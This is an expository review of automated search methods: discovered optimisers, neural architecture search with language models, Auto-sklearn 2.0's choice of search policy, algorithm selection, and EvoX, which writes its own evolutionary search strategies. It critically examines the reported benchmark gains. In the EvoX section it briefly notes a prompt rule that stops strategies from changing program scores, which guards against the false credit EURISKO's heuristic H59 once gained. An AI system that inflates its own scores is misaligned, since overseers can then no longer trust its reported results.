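Some later searches have discovered learning rules that compete with the best hand-designed ones. In 2023, Chen, Liang and other Google researchers published Lion, an optimiser, which is a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. They found it by an evolutionary search over programs, starting from the popular optimiser AdamW. Lion averages the current gradient with earlier ones and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step. It stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two.

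*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for agents that learn by trial and error. Its system, DiscoRL, represents the learning rule as a neural network. Many agents use the rule to learn Atari games, and gradient descent adjusts the rule so that they earn more reward. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed ones on Atari. It also worked in games that weren't used to discover it, such as NetHack, and a version discovered using a wider range of games performed even better.

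Finding a better learning rule does not by itself improve the search strategy, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern how a system improves. A learning rule determines how one network changes as it trains, and a search strategy determines which learning rule to try next. If Chen and colleagues repeated the search that found Lion, evolution would choose parents and mutations exactly as before. Likewise, DiscoRL's rule trains the agents that play the games, but a gradient method that people wrote trains the rule.

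A discovered rule could still speed up later searches if someone used it in them. For example, Lion could train Zoph and Le's controller, which learns by gradient descent. A rule that trains candidates faster would also reduce the compute needed for each evaluation. These gains might compound, but neither system applies the rules it discovers to its own search.

### Architecture search with language models

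A language model can write the code for any network it can describe, so the search no longer needs a fixed set of operations. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) contrasts this with older NAS and uses language-model agents to propose new architectures for language models.

ASI-Arch's creators made the boldest claims, at first presenting it as superintelligence for AI research. The revised paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes it more modestly. ASI-Arch looks for better forms of linear attention, which needs less computation than the standard mechanism language models use to relate words. In 1,350 of its 1,773 experiments on very small models, the new design beat an existing one called DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of these designs at a larger size, and 105 achieved what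 they call state-of-the-art results.

The best of five ASI-Arch designs trained at 1.3 billion parameters averaged 52.01 percent over 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The claim that ASI-Arch achieved nearly three times the human improvement comes from comparing these two gains.

The 0.97 figure calls for caution because it belongs to the best of five finalists, and the same model gained only 0.25 on the six benchmarks not used in the search. Small differences in these averages can also mislead. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, mostly because of one benchmark. The new designs also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 percent more memory, but received the same amount of training text, so a comparison at equal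 compute would have been a harder test.

A language model classified where each design's components came from. In the 105 best designs, it judged only 6.6 percent of the components to be original and attributed the rest to published papers or the system's own earlier experiments. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same top scores as ASI-Arch, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Xu and colleagues also emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This suggests that more computing produces more discoveries, but not that the system became better at discovering. If its improvements had compounded, successful designs would have grown faster than the number of experiments. ASI-Arch's search strategy was fixed throughout. It modified one of the ten best designs so far and showed the language model four others from the top 50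 as inspiration.

The critique from 2019 also applies to searches that use language models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with a simpler method on nine mathematical problems. In the simpler method, a language model writes a batch of programs, then writes more after seeing a random selection of those that ran. With a budget of 20 dollars per problem, the simpler method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so this result shows at most that the two methods are roughly equal. On one problem, where lower values are better, both methods improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When people restated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, both reached 0.3482.

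If the design space matters this much, a system might gain more by redesigning the space than by improving the search method. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system in which a language model creates the design space. The model designs a network, then replaces some of the parts with slots, each with several interchangeable versions of the part. A conventional NAS method then searches the combinations. AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, but in repeated runs on six tasks, the NAS stage reliably improved the language model's own design on only three.

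Within these spaces, evolution and random search each won on three of the six tasks. On one image task, random search had an error of 11.28 percent after 160 trials in the language model's space, compared with 69.10 percent after 1,000 trials in an earlier space that people designed. AgentNAS automates part of the outer loop that people usually perform, but it doesn't change its search strategy.

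Choosing which agent proposes the next design can also help. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, backgrounds in different scientific fields and a shared budget of 80 proposals. Each agent first proposes one design. A bandit rule then picks each subsequent proposer, with a reward for each design that sets a new record. Unlike UCB1, the rule gives results less weight as they age.

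The team's best design outperformed the strong baseline GDN2 in every category of test at 1.3 billion parameters. This comparison was fairer than ASI-Arch's because designs that needed more computing were trained on less text, which kept the total computing equal. Within the same budget, the bandit rule also produced better designs than giving every agent an equal chance. That puts the system at step 3 of the scale, with the 16 agents as its menu.

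## Auto-sklearn 2.0: AutoML that chooses its own search policy

Most architecture searches use the same search method on every dataset, as did the first version of Auto-sklearn, an AutoML program for tabular data. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2020) describes how the second version picks one of eight search policies for each new dataset. AutoML can therefore choose its own search strategy, contrary to a common claim. In tests, however, choosing a policy for each dataset performed barely better than finding one good policy and using it on all of them.

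### The AutoML problem

A bank that wants to predict which loans will fail needs a pipeline: some steps to prepare the data, a learning algorithm, and settings for both. The best settings depend on the algorithm and the best algorithm depends on the data, so AutoML systems usually search for all of them together. With a time limit, the task is to

find the λ in Λ that minimises E(λ), subject to t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ < T.

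Here λ describes one complete pipeline, and Λ is the design space, the set of all pipelines the system can build. E(λ) is the pipeline's estimated error on new data. The system tries n pipelines, which take times t₁ to tₙ to evaluate, and T is the total time allowed.

To estimate E, the system has to hold back some of its training data. The quickest way is holdout, where the system trains the pipeline once and tests it on the part held back. In K-fold cross-validation, the system divides the data into K parts and trains the pipeline K times, testing it on a different part each time. It then averages the errors. Ten-fold cross-validation usually gives a steadier estimate than holdout but takes about ten times as long, so the system can try far fewer pipelines.

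The formula does not specify the search method. The first Auto-sklearn, from 2015, used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial with a statistical model, as Vizier did for cookie recipes. Its design space came to include 16 classifiers, 14 preprocessing methods and 122 settings. It began each search with the pipelines that had worked on the most similar previous datasets.

This version won the first of a series of public AutoML competitions, in which programs had less than 20 minutes to deliver their predictions. But it failed on one track because it ran out of time while calculating the statistics it used to compare datasets. Modified versions of the program also left people to make several decisions, such as whether to use holdout or cross-validation. Feurer and colleagues wanted to automate those decisions too.

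### What a policy contains

Each policy combines a way of validating pipelines, a way of dividing the time, and a portfolio of pipelines to try first. Pipelines are validated by holdout or by cross-validation with three, five or ten folds. With two ways of dividing the time, this makes eight combinations, each with its own portfolio.

One way to divide the time is to train every pipeline in full. The other, successive halving, trains each pipeline briefly, drops the weaker ones and trains the rest for longer. For example, it might train 16 pipelines for 10 rounds each, the best 4 for 40 rounds, and the best of those for 160. That takes 480 rounds, compared with 2,560 to train all 16 in full. However, successive halving can drop a pipeline that improves slowly at first but would have performed best after full training.

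No policy is best for every dataset and time limit. With a ten-minute limit, ten-fold cross-validation with full training did best on the sylvine dataset but was among the worst on the adult dataset. On a dataset of chess endgames, three-fold cross-validation with successive halving did best in ten minutes, but several other policies were competitive with it when given an hour.

### Building a portfolio greedily

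A portfolio is a list of 32 pipelines that Auto-sklearn 2.0 tries before starting Bayesian optimisation. To find candidates, Feurer and colleagues ran the older program on 208 datasets with ten times the user's time limit and kept the best pipeline for each. They then tested every candidate on every dataset and rescaled the errors so that 0 was the best result on each dataset and 1 was the worst.

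Taking the 32 candidates with the lowest average errors would be a mistake, because many of them might be good at the same things. Instead, the program builds the list one pipeline at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the error of the whole portfolio. A portfolio's error on a dataset is the error of its best member. These invented figures show how the method works with four candidates and room for two:

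| Pipeline | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The program gives the empty portfolio an error of 1. It first picks A, which lowers the average to 0.40. D has the next best average, but adding it would not lower the portfolio's average further, because A is at least as good on every dataset. Adding B lowers the average to 0.25. Adding C would do the same, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the pipeline it trained first.

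The best pair is B and C, with an average error of 0.10. The greedy method missed it because A looked best alone. Still, it reduced the error by 0.75, which is 83 percent of the best pair's 0.90 reduction.

The greedy method always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a pipeline never helps a large portfolio more than it would have helped a smaller part of it. Suppose the best portfolio has p members, and there is still a gap between its reduction and the greedy portfolio's. Adding all p members to the greedy portfolio would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/p of it alone. The greedy method adds the most helpful pipeline, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/p of the gap. After p steps, at most (1 − 1/p)ᵖ remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. If the greedy portfolio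 can have five times as many members as the best one, it achieves at least 99 percent of the same reduction.

This guarantee covers only the datasets used to build the portfolio, and it assumes the system can identify the best member for each. The portfolio helps on a new dataset only if that dataset resembles the earlier ones.

### The selector and its backup

The selector solves Rice's problem, with datasets as the problem instances and policies in place of algorithms.

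To train the selector, Feurer and colleagues ran all eight policies on the 208 datasets. For each of the 28 pairs of policies, they then trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to predict which of the two would do better. They gave more weight to datasets on which the two policies' performance differed widely. For a new dataset, each forest predicts the better policy in its pair, and the selector combines these predictions as votes. The forests use only the dataset's number of rows and number of columns, which a program can read almost instantly.

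A selector like this can fail badly on a dataset much larger than any it was trained on, for instance by choosing a policy too slow to finish. The system therefore checks whether any of the 208 datasets has at least as many rows and columns as the new one. If none does, it uses holdout with successive halving instead of the selector's choice, because that policy needs the least compute.

### How much the choice of policy helped

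Feurer and colleagues tested the system on 39 other datasets, running it ten times on each. The table gives average errors, scaled from the best to the worst result on each dataset, so lower is better. The second and third rows come from an experiment that added improvements to the old version one at a time.

| System | Error after 10 minutes | Error after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-sklearn 1.0 | 16.21 | 7.17 |
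| 1.0 with saved intermediate results | 5.29 | 3.98 |
| The same with a portfolio | 3.70 | 3.08 |
| One policy for all datasets, the best on average | 3.69 | 2.44 |
| Auto-sklearn 2.0, a policy for each dataset | 3.58 | 2.47 |
| Perfect selector | 2.33 | 1.22 |

Auto-sklearn 2.0 cut the old version's error by a factor of 4.5 in ten-minute runs and by a factor of three in hour-long runs. It also did better in ten minutes than the old version did in an hour. In a separate comparison with the old version, three other AutoML programs and a tuned random forest, it had the best average rank and the best result on 19 of the 39 datasets.

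Most of this improvement comes from a change in how pipelines are trained, not from choosing a policy. On several large datasets, the old version began with pipelines that ran out of time or memory, which left it with few usable results. The new version uses only algorithms that train in rounds and saves their results after each round, so even an unfinished pipeline gives a usable result. This change alone accounts for 86 percent of the reduction in the ten-minute runs.

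The fairest test of the selector is to compare it with the single best policy, the one that did best on average over the 208 earlier datasets. The selector was better by 0.11 after ten minutes, which was not statistically significant, and worse by 0.03 after an hour. It closed about 8 percent of the gap between the single best policy and a perfect selector in the ten-minute runs and none of it in the one-hour runs, whereas the selectors that Kerschke and colleagues surveyed closed at least 25 percent. When Feurer and colleagues trained the selector on slightly different data, it beat the single best policy after an hour, scoring 2.32 against 2.38 (lower is better).

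Other parts of the system mattered much more. Removing the backup rule raised the error after an hour from 2.47 to 5.43, and removing portfolios raised the error after ten minutes from 3.58 to 5.63. Feurer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the selector had the greatest impact on performance. That is true compared with choosing a policy at random, which gave errors of 8.32 and 6.18, but few users would choose that way.

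Choosing the policy from data did help. In the competition version, people had chosen holdout with successive halving, which gave errors of 4.11 and 3.19. The single best policy, which a program picked using the 208 datasets, reduced these to 3.69 and 2.44. The program therefore found a better general policy than its designers had, but it could not reliably identify which datasets needed a different one. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the selector's only information about a dataset was the size of its table.

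Adding policies raises the best achievable performance but also makes it harder for the selector to choose well. When the selector had only the four policies that train every pipeline in full, its errors fell slightly, to 3.50 and 2.39, even though a perfect selector would have done worse with those four than with the larger set.

### What has overtaken it

More recent systems are generally more accurate than Auto-sklearn. AutoGluon, for example, concentrates on combining many different models and spends less effort tuning each. *I-MCTS* (2025) compares both programs with agents based on language models. In predicting the strength of concrete, a version of Auto-sklearn scored 17.4, AutoGluon 28.3 and the I-MCTS agent 47.3, where higher is better. Auto-sklearn still won on a dataset about clicks on adverts.

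Tabular foundation models eliminate most of the search. They are neural networks trained on huge numbers of synthetic tables to learn how columns tend to relate. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training. These models are usually tested on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its creators selected from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of these models.

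*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) added search back at the data preparation stage. A language-model agent rewrote the code that prepares data for a foundation model called TabFM, which was left unchanged. For a dataset on aircraft wing noise, the agent read the column names and calculated quantities that engineers use in acoustics, which reduced the error from 1.073 to 0.888.

TabArena ranks systems by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. AutoGluon's best version reached 1,668 in four hours, TabFM reached 1,785, and the best TabFM-Auto configuration reached 2,013. The last figure may be somewhat too high. The agent searched once per dataset, using the training rows of one split, but Fu and colleagues tested its code on every split, so some of the test rows had already helped to select the code.

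### Choosing per problem and during a run

Auto-sklearn 2.0 took its approach from older work on hard combinatorial problems, where matching the method to the problem helps much more. A standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values for the true-or-false variables in a logical formula that make it true, or proving that there are none. A program that solves one formula in a second may run for hours on another.

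*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that chooses a solver for each formula. The system first runs two solvers for a few seconds each to deal with easy cases. If neither succeeds, it calculates features of the formula, predicts how long each of its solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, the system tries the next best. If the features take too long to calculate, it runs a backup solver instead.

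SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. On a mixed collection of formulas that at least one solver could handle, a later version solved 92.9 percent within 20 minutes, compared with 62.9 percent for the best single solver. The lead was smaller on industrial formulas alone, at 93.1 to 85.9 percent, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the solvers may behave more alike on these formulas.

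SATzilla and Auto-sklearn 2.0 make their choice before the main run and keep to it, whereas OpenTuner (Ansel, Kamil and colleagues, 2014) keeps choosing as results come in. It searches for settings that make programs run faster, for example among the hundreds of options of the GCC compiler, which allow about 10⁸⁰⁶ combinations. By default, it chooses among four search techniques: a greedy mutation method, an evolutionary method and two hill climbers. They share a record of all results, so one technique can build on what another has found.

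A bandit rule, a variant of UCB1, gives the next trial to the technique with the highest value of

credit + C √(2 log n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of recent trials counted, nᵢ is how many of these used technique i, and C sets how much to explore. A technique's credit depends on which of its trials set a new record, with more weight on later ones. If a technique has had five trials and the first two set records, its credit is (1 + 2)/15 = 0.2. If the last two did instead, its credit is (4 + 5)/15 = 0.6. Because the rule drops old trials and gives recent successes more weight, it can adapt when the best technique changes during the search, which UCB1 handles poorly.

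OpenTuner made four test programs run 1.15 to 2.82 times as fast as the compiler's standard optimisation levels did. This is a good result for the whole system, but it does not show how much the bandit rule contributed, because the baseline used no search.

OpenTuner starts each task with no knowledge of which technique tends to work. Dynamic algorithm configuration combines the two approaches by learning from earlier problems how to change an algorithm's settings during a run. *Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2020) defines the goal as a policy that takes the problem, the current step and the algorithm's state, and returns a setting. A selector like SATzilla's is the special case in which the policy uses only the problem.

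The method is more demanding than selection. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) notes that the algorithm must allow changes while it runs and must report its state. It is also hard to tell which change helped when the result arrives only at the end. Researchers therefore often use reinforcement learning, which can learn from delayed rewards. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still does so.

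Adriaensen and colleagues tested how much switching heuristics during a run can help. They used a planning program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, guided at each step by one of four heuristics that estimate the remaining distance. For each of three types of problem, they trained a small neural network on 100 examples to choose the heuristic at every step. On 300 new problems, the best single heuristic solved 178. Perfectly choosing one heuristic for each problem and keeping it throughout would have solved 220. The learned policies solved an average of 233.9 over five training runs.

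A perfect selector is therefore an upper limit only for systems that choose once per problem. The learned policies' advantage came almost entirely from one of the three types, where they solved 81.7 problems and the perfect selector solved 67. On the other two types, the two performed about equally. Learning such a policy also takes a lot of data. In an experiment on learning rates, policies that varied the rate beat fixed rates only after more than 1,000 training runs.

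| System | What it chooses | When it chooses | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATzilla | One of 11 solvers | Once, before the main run | Solving times on earlier formulas |
| Auto-sklearn 2.0 | One of eight policies | Once, before the run | Results on 208 earlier datasets |
| OpenTuner | One of four search techniques | Before every trial | Recent results in the same run |
| The planner | One of four heuristics | At every step | 100 practice problems of each type |

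### Where AutoML ends

All four systems are at step 3 of the five-step scale because each selects its search strategy from a set of options. Auto-sklearn 2.0 is clearly AutoML, so an AutoML system can choose its own search strategy.

Auto-sklearn 2.0 chooses only part of its search strategy. The portfolio determines which pipelines it tries first, and successive halving determines which of them it continues to train. After that, Bayesian optimisation proposes new pipelines in the same way under all eight policies. This limit comes from the set of policies available, not from the method of selecting among them. Feurer and colleagues point out that the same selector could choose between entire AutoML systems, which use different kinds of search.

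Auto-sklearn 2.0 still differs from a system that rewrites its own search. It can only choose among validation methods and two ways of dividing the time that people wrote, so its errors cannot fall below the perfect selector's. People also set the size of the portfolio, the details of successive halving and the design space, though Feurer and colleagues hope to automate these choices later.

Auto-sklearn 2.0 also chooses only one policy per dataset, before the run starts. If the policy suits the dataset badly, the system keeps using it until time runs out. OpenTuner and the planner show that a system choosing from a menu can change its choice during a run. Feurer and colleagues suggest research on a backup that could change the validation method during a run.

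The most important difference for compounding is that the pipelines Auto-sklearn finds do not become part of its search process. A pipeline that predicts loan failures cannot search for better pipelines, so finding a good one does not make Auto-sklearn better at searching. The portfolio is a partial exception, because it consists of pipelines from earlier runs and makes later runs faster. People could in principle use Auto-sklearn 2.0 to find better candidates, build a new portfolio from them and repeat. Feurer and colleagues did only one round. A second would probably gain little, because the runs that produced the candidates already had ten times the normal time limit.

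Language models can add designs to the search space without changing the search strategy, as AgentNAS did for neural networks. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote new components for five existing types of model, such as alternative ways to prepare data or train the network. A standard optimiser then searched the combinations, so the search strategy remained at step 1. Over 45 datasets, the larger search spaces improved results by an average of 0.6 percent with no additional tuning time.

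Sergazinov and colleagues also had the agent run the whole search itself. Using a version of Autoresearch, the greedy hill climber, the agent tried 50 successive edits to one model's code. On four datasets, this did 0.1 percent worse than ordinary tuning of the original settings and cost 20 to 50 dollars per dataset. Combining the agent's components with the standard optimiser gave a 1.3 percent gain in the same number of trials. They attribute the agent's poor result to the greedy loop, which tests one edit at a time and builds no statistical model of which settings work. The agent could have written such a model, but the loop allowed it to edit only the program it was improving.

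## EvoX: writing new search strategies during a run

EvoX writes new search strategies while it runs, whereas Auto-sklearn 2.0 and OpenTuner choose from strategies that people wrote in advance. Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and the company Bespoke Labs published it in February 2026. It belongs to a family of systems that evolve programs by having a language model propose changes. Most of the other systems keep the search strategy their designers gave them.

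### Evolution with a language model

The best-known system in this family is AlphaEvolve, developed at Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts to improve, and adds an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores a program. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and a few other programs from a database of earlier attempts and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model generates edits to the parent, the evaluator scores the result, and promising programs go back into the database. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on this case since 1969.

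AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random. AlphaEvolve uses a language model, which makes the kinds of changes a programmer might make, so it can succeed with only thousands of candidates. But the model is given only the programs that the search strategy selects, using rules that people designed. One rule divides the programs into "islands", populations that develop separately and occasionally exchange members. Another, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best one in each cell, so an unusual program can survive even if others score higher.

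OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with similar rules. In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) list the settings they used for it, including five islands, a population of 40, and shares of 0.7 for exploiting good programs and 0.2 for exploring. Hugging Face's post *OpenEvolve* describes a run on a circle-packing problem in which progress stalled. The developers began a second phase with a larger population and a focus on "radical innovation", and the search then nearly matched AlphaEvolve's result. EvoX automates what the developers did themselves in this run, which was to notice the stagnation and change the strategy.

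ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), adapts more during a run. It has several formulas for choosing a parent. In one, the chance of choosing the program ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α. With three programs and α = 1, the chances are 55, 27 and 18 percent. If α is 0, the chances are equal, and if α is very large, the best program is almost always chosen. People set α, but a variant of the UCB1 bandit rule chooses which of several language models writes the next change. The rule's reward grows faster than the improvement, so one gain of 1 counts for more than ten gains of 0.1, which favours models that occasionally make large advances.

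Agrawal, Tan and colleagues designed GEPA (*GEPA*, 2025) mainly to improve prompts. It shows a language model the full record of a failed attempt, including error messages, and asks for a revision. To choose a parent, it finds the best candidates on each test case, drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every case, and picks randomly from the rest, favouring those that are best on more cases. If A is best on two cases and B on a third, A becomes the parent two-thirds of the time. A third candidate that comes second on every case is never the parent, even if it has the highest average score.

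| System | How it chooses a parent | What adapts during a run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Islands and a grid of program types | Optionally, the instructions in the prompt |
| OpenEvolve | Islands and a grid, with set shares for exploring and exploiting | None of the rules |
| ShinkaEvolve | A set formula based on rank, or on score and novelty | The choice of language model, and written advice |
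| GEPA | The best candidates on each test case | None of the rules |
| EvoX | Code that a language model writes during the run | The whole rule, including the choice of operator |

AlphaEvolve, an earlier system, can write part of its own search strategy, so its strategy is not entirely fixed. It has an optional feature in which a language model suggests instructions for the prompt, and these instructions evolve in their own database. They influence what kind of change the model tries, but AlphaEvolve can't rewrite how it selects parents.

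### How EvoX replaces a strategy

In EvoX, a strategy is a short Python program with two functions. One decides how to store each new candidate. The other returns a parent, some example programs and one of three operators: local refinement, structural variation or free-form change. Liu and colleagues describe a loop with five steps:

1. The search runs under the current strategy for a window of W candidates, normally 10 in a run of 100.
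2. EvoX measures how much the best score rose over the window and records a score for the strategy.
3. If the rise reaches a set threshold, the strategy stays in use. Otherwise, EvoX asks GPT-5 for a new one.
4. GPT-5 receives a successful earlier strategy to modify, several others with their scores, a description of the task, and a summary of the population. The summary includes the spread of scores, the time since the last significant improvement, and how often the search has reused the same parents.
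5. EvoX checks that the new code is valid and switches to it immediately. If the check fails, it tries again up to a limit and then keeps the old strategy.

All earlier candidates stay in the database when EvoX switches strategies, so a new strategy can use programs that an old one found but neglected. The prompt forbids strategies from changing any program's score, a rule meant to prevent the kind of false credit that EURISKO's heuristic H59 gained.

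### Scoring a strategy

EvoX scores a strategy by

(end − start) × log(1 + start) / √W

where "start" and "end" are the best task scores before and after the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting point, because improvements are usually harder to find there. With W = 10 and natural logarithms, a gain of 0.119 scores 0.016 from a start of 0.53 but only 0.007 from a start of 0.20. The √W term makes no difference to the ranking when all windows are the same length.

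The formula rates a strategy 0 if the score it improves starts at 0, however large the gain. This affects the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle among them as large as possible. In one run, the first strategy raised the normalised score from 0 to 0.853 over 26 candidates. If the formula treats those candidates as one window, it rates that strategy 0 and the last strategy, which added 0.021, about 0.005.

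The ranking also depends on the units of the task's score. In this invented example, B beats A on the original scale, but A beats B if the evaluator multiplies every task score by 100:

| Strategy | Start | Gain | Strategy score | Strategy score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0058 | 9.6 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0074 | 5.6 |

Rescaling the scores can change which strategy GPT-5 receives as an example to imitate, even though the task and the programs stay the same. The effect of the stagnation threshold also depends on the units, unless someone rescales the threshold to match.

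Ten candidates are also a small sample. If each candidate has a 10 percent chance of setting a new record, a strategy will go ten trials without setting one 35 percent of the time. EvoX would then replace a strategy that was just unlucky.

### A run on signal processing

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that filters noise from a changing signal. A good filter must stay close to the true signal, remove noise, respond quickly and report few false changes of trend. These goals conflict, since heavier smoothing usually slows a filter's response.

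The run began with a strategy that picked the parent and examples at random and allowed free-form changes. It produced simple moving averages and soon stalled. After 20 candidates, EvoX switched to refining the best program, which helped little because that program was also a moving average.

After 40 candidates, EvoX switched to a strategy that selected parents and examples that were good at different goals. It might, for instance, pair a smooth but slow filter with a more responsive one. The language model combined such programs, and the score rose by 0.119. By candidate 60, many new programs had similar scores, so the next strategy favoured parents that had rarely been used and prompted the language model for structural changes, which raised the score by another 0.056. From candidate 90, a strategy of small refinements added 0.022.

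These three jumps account for about four-fifths of the total rise in score, from 0.499 to 0.743. The final score was 34.1 percent higher than that of a baseline that kept the random strategy throughout. EvoX also did better on average over three runs with the same language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scoring 0.735 compared with 0.553 for the random strategy.

The result with GPT-5 generating the programs is less clear, because the paper gives two different averages for EvoX, 0.711 and 0.658. GEPA averaged 0.689, so only the higher figure puts EvoX ahead.

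The run shows that changing strategies helped, but not that EvoX had to write them. Greedy refinement, bandit rules and sampling by several objectives are familiar methods that people could have supplied in advance. A system at step 3 of the five-step scale might then have found a similar sequence by selecting among them. Liu and colleagues compare EvoX with several fixed strategies but not with such a selector.

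### Results on 196 tasks

The full evaluation covers 8 mathematics tasks (including signal processing), 6 problems in computer systems, 10 programming contests and 172 problems from Frontier-CS, a benchmark of open-ended computer science problems. The open systems normally had 100 iterations per task. On the mathematics and systems tasks, each method had three runs with GPT-5 and three with Gemini.

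EvoX matched or beat the averages of OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve in 23 of the 28 combinations of these 14 tasks and two models. It also exceeded AlphaEvolve's published result on circle packing, 2.636 to 2.635. The search strategy may not explain that difference, because AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 and EvoX used much newer models. AlphaEvolve's own tests showed that better language models improve its results.

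The best evidence for EvoX comes from Frontier-CS, which has 172 problems, so differences in overall scores are less likely to be luck. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 matches the best known solution. EvoX had a median of 75.5 and a mean of 62.6. Its median was 34 percent higher than OpenEvolve's and GEPA's, and 63 percent higher than ShinkaEvolve's. Its mean was 22 to 30 percent higher than the means of those three systems.

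Liu and colleagues report results for the random starting strategy only on the mathematics and systems tasks, where it often did better than the designed strategies. With GPT-5, its average was better than OpenEvolve's on five of the six systems tasks. Random choice had also rivalled elaborate methods in neural architecture search.

On Cloudcast, where the task is to send data between cloud regions cheaply, random selection with Gemini did almost as well as EvoX. Its average cost was 630, compared with 624 for EvoX and between 708 and 950 for the other three systems. On LLM-SQL, a database task, random selection beat EvoX, 0.738 to 0.728. A strong language model can evidently make good progress on some tasks from almost any parent, so a better strategy adds little.

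The cost comparison used GPT-5 on the Heilbronn triangle problem. To pass a score of 0.031, EvoX and GEPA each needed less than $1 of model use, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. EvoX therefore had no clear cost advantage over GEPA at this target, which Liu and colleagues did not mention in their online announcement. GEPA then stopped improving at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339.

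But 0.0339 was the best of EvoX's three runs. Its average was 0.0316, marginally below GEPA's 0.0317 and ShinkaEvolve's 0.0319.

### A test with forty runs

In *Evolution or Illusion*, IBM researchers Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) have since tested EvoX with many more runs. They ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve forty times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. AdaEvolve adjusts its exploration and budget during a run but does not write new strategies.

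The ranking depended on how many runs each method was given. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best average for a single run, but EvoX had the best result when each method kept the best of forty runs. EvoX's single-run average there was less than 1 percent above OpenEvolve's, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a 26 percent lead from three runs with GPT-5. The different model and longer runs may explain part of the difference, but rankings based on three runs are unreliable.

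Counting iterations also hides differences in how much computation they use. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead counted tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Each EvoX candidate took about 27,000 tokens on average, 17 percent more than one from OpenEvolve. Writing a program from the task description alone took 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, because the prompt contained no earlier programs.

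They then gave each method the same number of tokens as independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch and the user keeps the best. This differs from EvoX's random strategy, which modifies earlier programs. The table shows each method's best score divided by that of independent sampling, so 1.00 means that evolution did no better.

| Task | EvoX | AdaEvolve | OpenEvolve |
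|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Cloudcast | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Circle packing | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| PRISM (placing AI models on processors) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

EvoX matched or beat the other two methods on every task, but never led OpenEvolve's fixed strategy by more than 0.06. On most tasks, evolution of any kind added little. These margins are conservative because the pool of independent programs ran out while the evolutionary methods were still improving.

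The language model also matters. Evolution gained more on the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. EvoX scored 1.15 on PRISM and 1.25 on transaction scheduling, compared with 1.06 and 1.15 for OpenEvolve, but on Cloudcast it scored 1.53 and OpenEvolve scored 1.55. Writing strategies can therefore help, but how much depends on the task and the model.

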